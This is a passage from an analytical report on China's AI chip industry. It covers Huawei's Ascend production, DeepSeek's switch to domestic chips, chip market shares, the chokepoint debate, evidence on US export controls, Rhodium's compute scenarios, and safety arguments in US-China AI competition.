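5.3 × 1/3 ≈ 1.8 times the processing power

The ratio is closer to 1.7, because a 910C is slightly less than a third as fast. CloudMatrix can do 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's NVL72. It has 3.6 times the memory but draws 4.1 times the power, so the same calculation takes about 2.5 times as much electricity (4.1 ÷ 1.67). An NVL72 draws around 140 kilowatts, so CloudMatrix draws well over half a megawatt.

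Patel, Nishball and Xie think China has enough electricity for this, because since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid. I think the number of chips is the more serious problem. Each 910C contains two processor dies and, based on their figures for Huawei's stockpile, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. One CloudMatrix has 384 of these chips, so it uses 768 dies and about 3,000 memory stacks.

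China can build more power stations without foreign consent, but in 2025 it could not make enough processor dies or memory for its AI chips. Every Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C that outside investigators had taken apart by April 2025 contained dies from TSMC, and most of the memory came from Samsung.

Estimates of Ascend production differ widely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Huawei made 507,000 chips in 2024, two and a half times the commonly reported figure of 200,000, and forecast 805,000 for 2025. They expected output to collapse in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out, because CXMT could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Huawei instead shipped 572,000 in the first six months of 2026. Its Ascend 950 generation uses memory that Huawei designed itself, which may explain much of the difference, but the company has said little about how that memory is made. Supply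 is still short, and The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%.

Huawei plans to start selling the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of its predecessor. According to its 2025 roadmap, the 950 does one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so the 970 would do four quadrillion. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about 4.5 quadrillion. Huawei is therefore relying on ever larger clusters of chips, and says it will soon be able to link up to 100,000 of them.

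Huawei is also trying to make its Ascend chips easier to program. In August 2025 it said it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA. This would let outside developers fix slow routines and add missing ones without waiting for Huawei's engineers. But CANN still needs much more tuning to match CUDA, and outside developers will do that work only if they expect to use Ascend for a long time.

### DeepSeek's attempt to switch

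After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged the company, one of China's leading AI developers, to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* relays a Financial Times report that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend for its next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers in its office. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025).

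Those faults do more damage in training. Thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow connection holds up all of them and a crash can send the run back to its last saved copy. A finished model can run on a small group of chips, and if one group fails, another can take over its users.

DeepSeek has since designed its models with domestic chips in mind. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described V3.1 as optimised for them. The V4 models of 2026 support Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to more than a quarter of the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. These chips are for running models, and The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely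 on Nvidia chips.

### What the figures count

By number of chips, domestic substitution has moved quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026:

| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China |
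|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000 chips, down 44% in a year) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

The five Chinese companies in the table had 47% between them. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put the total Chinese share above half.

Chip counts are a poor guide to computing power. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34%, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Assuming all of Huawei's chips were as fast as the 910C, Huawei supplied more than four times as much processing power as Nvidia if Nvidia's chips were all H20s, but less than a third as much if they were all B200s. On the same assumption about Huawei's chips, the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more processing power than all the AI chips Huawei shipped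 in those six months.

Market shares also don't show how much of a chip labelled "domestic" is Chinese. Ding raised this problem with an older official target for China to make 70% of the chips it used by 2025. The target counted all chips made in China, including those from factories owned by Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. These companies must follow American export controls to keep buying American equipment, so a new Samsung factory in China could raise measured self-sufficiency without making China's chip supply any less vulnerable to those controls.

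China was far from the target even with the foreign plants included. Ding cites a forecast by the research firm IC Insights that China would make only 21% of the chips it uses by 2026. He also notes that the United States would fail the same test, because in 2019 it had 11% of the world's chipmaking capacity but bought 25% of the chips.

Another official measure, from the 2006 plan, was China's spending on imported technology divided by its spending on research and development. The aim was to reduce this ratio to 30%. If China spends 40 billion yuan on imports and 100 billion on research, the ratio is 40%. If research spending rises to 160 billion, the ratio falls to 25%, even though China spends as much on imports as before.

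Scorecards of many separate goals have a similar weakness. The South China Morning Post found in 2024 that China had met 86% of more than 260 goals connected with the 2015 industrial plan Made in China 2025, but advanced lithography was among the failures. A score for the newspaper's 35 technologies would depend on what counted as success. Huawei has EDA tools for 14-nanometre chips, so China has solved EDA if a working Chinese product is enough, but it has not yet solved EDA, chips or lithography if it must be able to manage without imports.

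Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now has his own goal of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. American Affairs describes it as attainable in some areas. But a chokehold depends on the inputs China still lacks, and a factory with 70% of what it needs may be unable to make anything. ZTE had to halt operations in 2018 because it lacked parts.

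## Disputes over the diagnosis and over export controls

### Liu Yadong and the quarrel over hype

Liu Yadong edited Science and Technology Daily when it ran the list of 35 technologies. On 21 June 2018, while the series was still running, he told a seminar that China's large gap with the West in science and technology should be common knowledge. He said the gap had become a problem because people who hyped Chinese achievements had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves", as Leng reported in *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*.

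State media had been calling high-speed rail, electronic payment, bike sharing and online shopping China's "four new great inventions", although high-speed rail did not originate there. Liu thought such boasting also did diplomatic damage by helping people abroad present China as a threat, according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor*. Judging from the speech, he seems to have meant the series partly to counter complacency, which may be why it covered both products that foreign governments could withhold and things that China simply did badly.

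Hu Xijin, editor of the nationalist Global Times, welcomed the speech, and the party newspaper People's Daily ran similar commentaries online. By August the tone had changed. South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth* describes a People's Daily commentary that rejected the idea that Chinese overconfidence had provoked the trade war. Its author wrote that an economy of China's size could no more keep a low profile than an elephant could hide behind a small tree. Days later People's Daily endorsed an essay by Yuan Lanfeng, a researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China, who criticised both the hype and the people who dismissed every Chinese achievement as fake.

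Liu held to his position in a second speech that month. He said both the public and scientists lacked "scientific spirit", meaning the pursuit of truth and a tolerance of failure, and he blamed this for weak basic research and academic fraud. If he was right, ending American sanctions would not end China's dependence, because much of the cause is domestic.

### The Tsinghua rumour

In September 2023, two weeks after Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, a rumour spread online that Tsinghua University had broken the lithography chokehold. One video advertised a light source 40 times as powerful as the one in an EUV machine. Other posts claimed that China was already building a lithography factory in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing.

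In *The Internet reports that Tsinghua has broken through the lithography technology chokehold*, a WeChat essay, the science writer Wang Jie (2023) urged everyone to calm down, explaining that the factory did not exist and that the research was old. In 2010, physicists had proposed the method, which uses a particle accelerator to produce EUV light, and the Tsinghua paper dated from 2021. On an optimistic schedule, China would need five years to build a research facility, three to get a successful test and five more to develop a commercial light source.

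After those 13 years China would have one of the three main parts of a lithography machine. It would still need the mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to within about an atom of perfectly smooth, and the wafer-positioning stage, which has 55,000 precision parts. ASML itself makes only 15% of the parts in an EUV machine. Wang concluded that no country, including the United States, could build the most advanced lithography machine alone within 20 years, and that international cooperation was the best solution.

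This contradicts the last step of the official argument, that China must build the technology at home. But cooperation requires partners, and the governments of the countries that make the parts are blocking the machine's sale to China. Wang's 20-year estimate may also be too pessimistic for what China needs. In July 2026, Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin, an Asia Society fellow, that a usable domestic EUV machine was about five years away (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Both estimates could be right, because a usable machine could be a generation behind ASML's best and contain some foreign parts.

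### Pen tips and reluctant buyers

Some Chinese industry experts think people call too many technologies neck-strangling. The term has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition greatly affects how many companies qualify. According to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, the bank Morgan Stanley found that about one in five companies listing on Shanghai's Star Market in 2026 worked on a technological chokepoint, while about 60% contributed to supply-chain self-sufficiency. A government that supports the second group has to spread its money across about three times as many companies.

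The reply is that nobody knows in advance what a foreign government will cut off. Few people expected Washington to halt sales of chip design software by letter in May 2025. This uncertainty justifies keeping a long list of risks and stockpiling the cheap items on it, but not starting an expensive replacement programme for every item. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) describes a method for choosing among the items, proposed by Zhang Zhihe, a Chinese scholar of innovation. It combines patent data with the Delphi method, which uses structured questionnaires to collect expert judgement. The questionnaires could in principle cover foreign governments' intentions, which cannot be learned from patent data.

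Lin Xueping, an industry analyst, argues in his book *Supply Chain Attack and Defense* that a list of products shows only a small part of the problem, because it leaves out the many suppliers and processes each product depends on. China's attempt to make its own ballpoint pen tips is an example. The science ministry started the project in 2011, and the state-owned steelmaker TISCO spent five years and 60 million yuan of public money on it. TISCO succeeded, and its shares rose by nearly 30%.

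Pen makers were reluctant to buy the new tips because the steel did not work well with their Swiss machine tools or their Japanese and German ink. Steel mills had little reason to run a production line for so little metal. Years later, China reportedly still imported 80% of its ballpoints.

Chinese scholars who accept the neck-strangling diagnosis have drawn much the same lesson as Lin. In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China offered an emergency grant for research on the problem, and six scholars, including Zhang, had a year to produce recommendations. Chen Jin of Tsinghua University, who led the main project, and a co-author argued that government departments coordinated too poorly to solve the problem and needed a body above them. The party created such a body in 2023, though Laha thinks officials were probably already considering many of the scholars' ideas. Zhang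 recommended research platforms that connect several industries, because no company or institute could develop such technologies alone.

Huawei's network of chip suppliers is an attempt to do this, so Lin's criticism applies better to the newspaper's list than to current chip policy. Chips also differ from pen tips in two ways that favour success. The market is large enough to support specialised suppliers, and foreign governments have stopped sales. No one was threatening to embargo pen tips, so pen makers had no reason to accept worse domestic ones.

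CSET found in the 2018 newspaper series that many Chinese companies, both state-owned and private, shared the pen makers' reluctance. They bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and they cared more about their brands and profits than about industrial policy. Universities and research institutes made breakthroughs that no company turned into products. On this reading, China depended on imports partly because Chinese buyers wanted them, and inventing more substitutes would not have helped much.

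Sanctions have since given Chinese buyers a reason to switch to domestic chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that users of older kinds of chip are switching because they want protection against future controls, the government is pushing them, and the domestic chips have improved. China now has about half the world's capacity to make these older chips.

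For AI chips, it is harder to distinguish what buyers want from what they are allowed to buy. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, more than two years after the October 2022 controls had given them good reason to worry about supply. After Washington lifted its brief ban on the H20, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security. Developers still train their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia's chips, through partners abroad, according to Graylin. The sanctions therefore changed what the Chinese government wanted more than what AI developers wanted, and CSET's explanation still holds for training.

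### Do export controls slow China down?

American critics argue that export controls have produced the competitor they were meant to prevent. Daniel Castro, of the think tank ITIF, writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Tech Policy Press) that the controls convinced Chinese companies they had to become self-sufficient, and that companies which once preferred American chips now design products for Chinese ones. Supporters reply that the controls are meant to delay China. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that even imperfect controls can raise China's costs and give the United States time to deploy its own AI first.

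The most detailed evidence comes from *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's research centre. It covers monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, chipmaking equipment and related products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian exporters between January 2017 and August 2024. It examines four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

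Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in exports to China of products that Washington restricted with the change in exports of products it left unrestricted. The two groups moved in parallel before the controls, so any gap that opened afterwards is probably an effect of the controls. The model also accounts for events that affected all of one country's trade with China in a given month, such as a general tariff.

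The model produces a coefficient β for each group of products, which converts into a percentage like this:

change in exports = e^β − 1

For American chip exports to China, β was −0.243, a fall of about 22%. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.125 and a 95% range from a fall of 39% to almost no change. For equipment exports from the other countries, β was 0.508, a rise of 66%, worth about $11.45 billion a year. The 95% range for that rise is 38% to 100%, so equipment sales almost certainly increased.

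European equipment exports to China rose by 139% and Japanese ones by 65%, while American ones did not change significantly. Taiwan, whose chip industry is closely tied to America's, was the only place whose exports of chips and equipment both fell. China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to factories that China had planned years earlier.

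These results show that American controls did not cut China's overall access to chipmaking equipment during the period. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the trade categories do not separate the machines that matter most for advanced chips from the rest. Bonnet and colleagues say they cannot judge whether the controls held back China's most advanced technology. Some of the increase was also probably stockpiling, since Chinese companies expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls, as both did in 2023. In that case the boom would have been temporary, but the data end too early to show whether it was.

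The findings also cast doubt on the claim that controls quickly made China self-reliant. For equipment, at least, Chinese factories first responded by buying more from foreign suppliers. Those machines let China make more of its own chips, so it came to depend less on foreign chips but more on foreign equipment.

Other research suggests that the controls would have had more effect if America's allies had joined sooner. Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, reports on a working paper by the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão. They combined licensing data with a model of production and trade, and estimated that coordinated controls reduce a target country's imports of the restricted goods substantially more than American controls alone do. The comparison comes from a model, but it fits what happened to European and Japanese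 equipment sales.

Bonnet and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese companies that had relied on American imports became more innovative after controls hit them, while their American suppliers became less innovative. They also cite Crosignani and colleagues, who found that American suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs after controls covered their Chinese customers, and that the Chinese companies reorganised their supply chains. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* includes a reply to the point about profits, which is that American companies need to stay ahead of their rivals, even if they miss some sales. This reply assumes that governments also block non-American sources, which they often did not do between 2022 and 2024.

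In September 2026 several news outlets reported that export controls had helped China remove its chokepoints. The evidence was Morgan Stanley's count of 229 companies that listed on the Star Market between 2022 and 2026, among which the share working on chokepoints rose from less than a tenth to about a fifth. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell from this count whether controls caused the rise. The share would also have risen if Chinese regulators had favoured such companies. Also, a company that lists has not necessarily removed a chokepoint, because it may fail, or make a product that nobody uses, as TISCO did.

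Critics of the controls also have to explain what would have happened without them. With electric cars, selling to China did not keep it dependent on the United States. Washington did not keep Tesla out of China, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how the suppliers Tesla helped develop there now serve its Chinese competitors, which have also hired most of its early Chinese employees. Chips may be different, since developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA software and drivers have no similar tie to Tesla, but China had announced its plan to replace foreign chips before the ZTE ban.

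Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a middle position for CSIS. He accepts that controls can delay China but says they cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he recommends narrower restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation. FDD agrees that controls can delay China. The value of that delay depends on how fast AI is advancing and on what the United States does in the meantime.

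After the July conference, Graylin concluded that the policy was "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". Chinese engineers told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind and that adapting models to them took up a lot of their time. He thought China had nevertheless made its workarounds permanent, so tighter controls would achieve less and less. Some were less permanent than they looked, including one of the most important, training on rented chips abroad, which the United States restricted in November.

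### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group tried to estimate how much American policy could still change. In its first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American AI chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls and withdraw the H200 licences, which raises the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12.

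By 2030 the ratio depends heavily on how many chips China can make:

| Scenario | Peak or 2027 ratio | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and regulated renting | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement more than triples America's relative lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak, but raises it by only about two-thirds if production is strong, because China then needs fewer of the chips that Washington can withhold.

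Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's chip industry and that selling to China would keep it dependent. If he was entirely right, strict enforcement would lead to strong Chinese production and a looser policy would lead to weak production. In the table, both combinations give a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030, so under strict enforcement the United States would have given up its Chinese sales for a lead that lasted only a few years.

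This would happen only if American sales weakened China's effort to make its own chips, and there is little sign that they would. Beijing held back imports of the H200 after Washington had approved them, and Rhodium expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance in any case. If Chinese production does not depend on American policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree.

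### Safety as an argument for and against

A lead of a few years would matter much more if AI systems could soon build their own successors without human help, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, thinks it may be close and dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast the most advanced AI is developed. In Rhodium's account of what this means for export controls, the United States can safely slow its own developers only if China slows down too, and denying China compute is a way to make that happen. Huang regarded self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, in which case a lead would matter less.

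The safety argument gives Washington a reason to want a large lead, but American companies also compete with one another and could just as easily use that lead to speed up as to slow down. The argument works only if the controls on China come with limits on American developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, as Nvidia has in selling chips to them.

Some people in China's AI industry think the export controls make AI more dangerous. Several told Graylin at the Shanghai conference that developers short of compute have less of it for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They argued that the United States would make more compute available if it really prioritized safety. The argument has some merit, because safety tests need the same chips that serve paying customers, and a company without enough chips will be tempted to serve the customers first.

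But a lack of compute is probably not the main obstacle to safety work in China. Graylin found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that the regulators are mostly concerned with controlling information. The developers gave little priority to the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. A company with those priorities would probably use extra chips to train a better model. Much safety testing also consists of running finished models, and Chinese chips can handle that better than training.

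The controls may do more harm to safety by damaging trust. If the United States cannot slow China enough by denying it chips, the two countries will need to agree to slow down together. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate, and several favoured an international standard for safety testing modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But they doubted that Washington would keep its promises, and their main grievance was export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its lists. Graylin suggests trying this with a few companies, which the United States could put back on the lists if China gave nothing in return.
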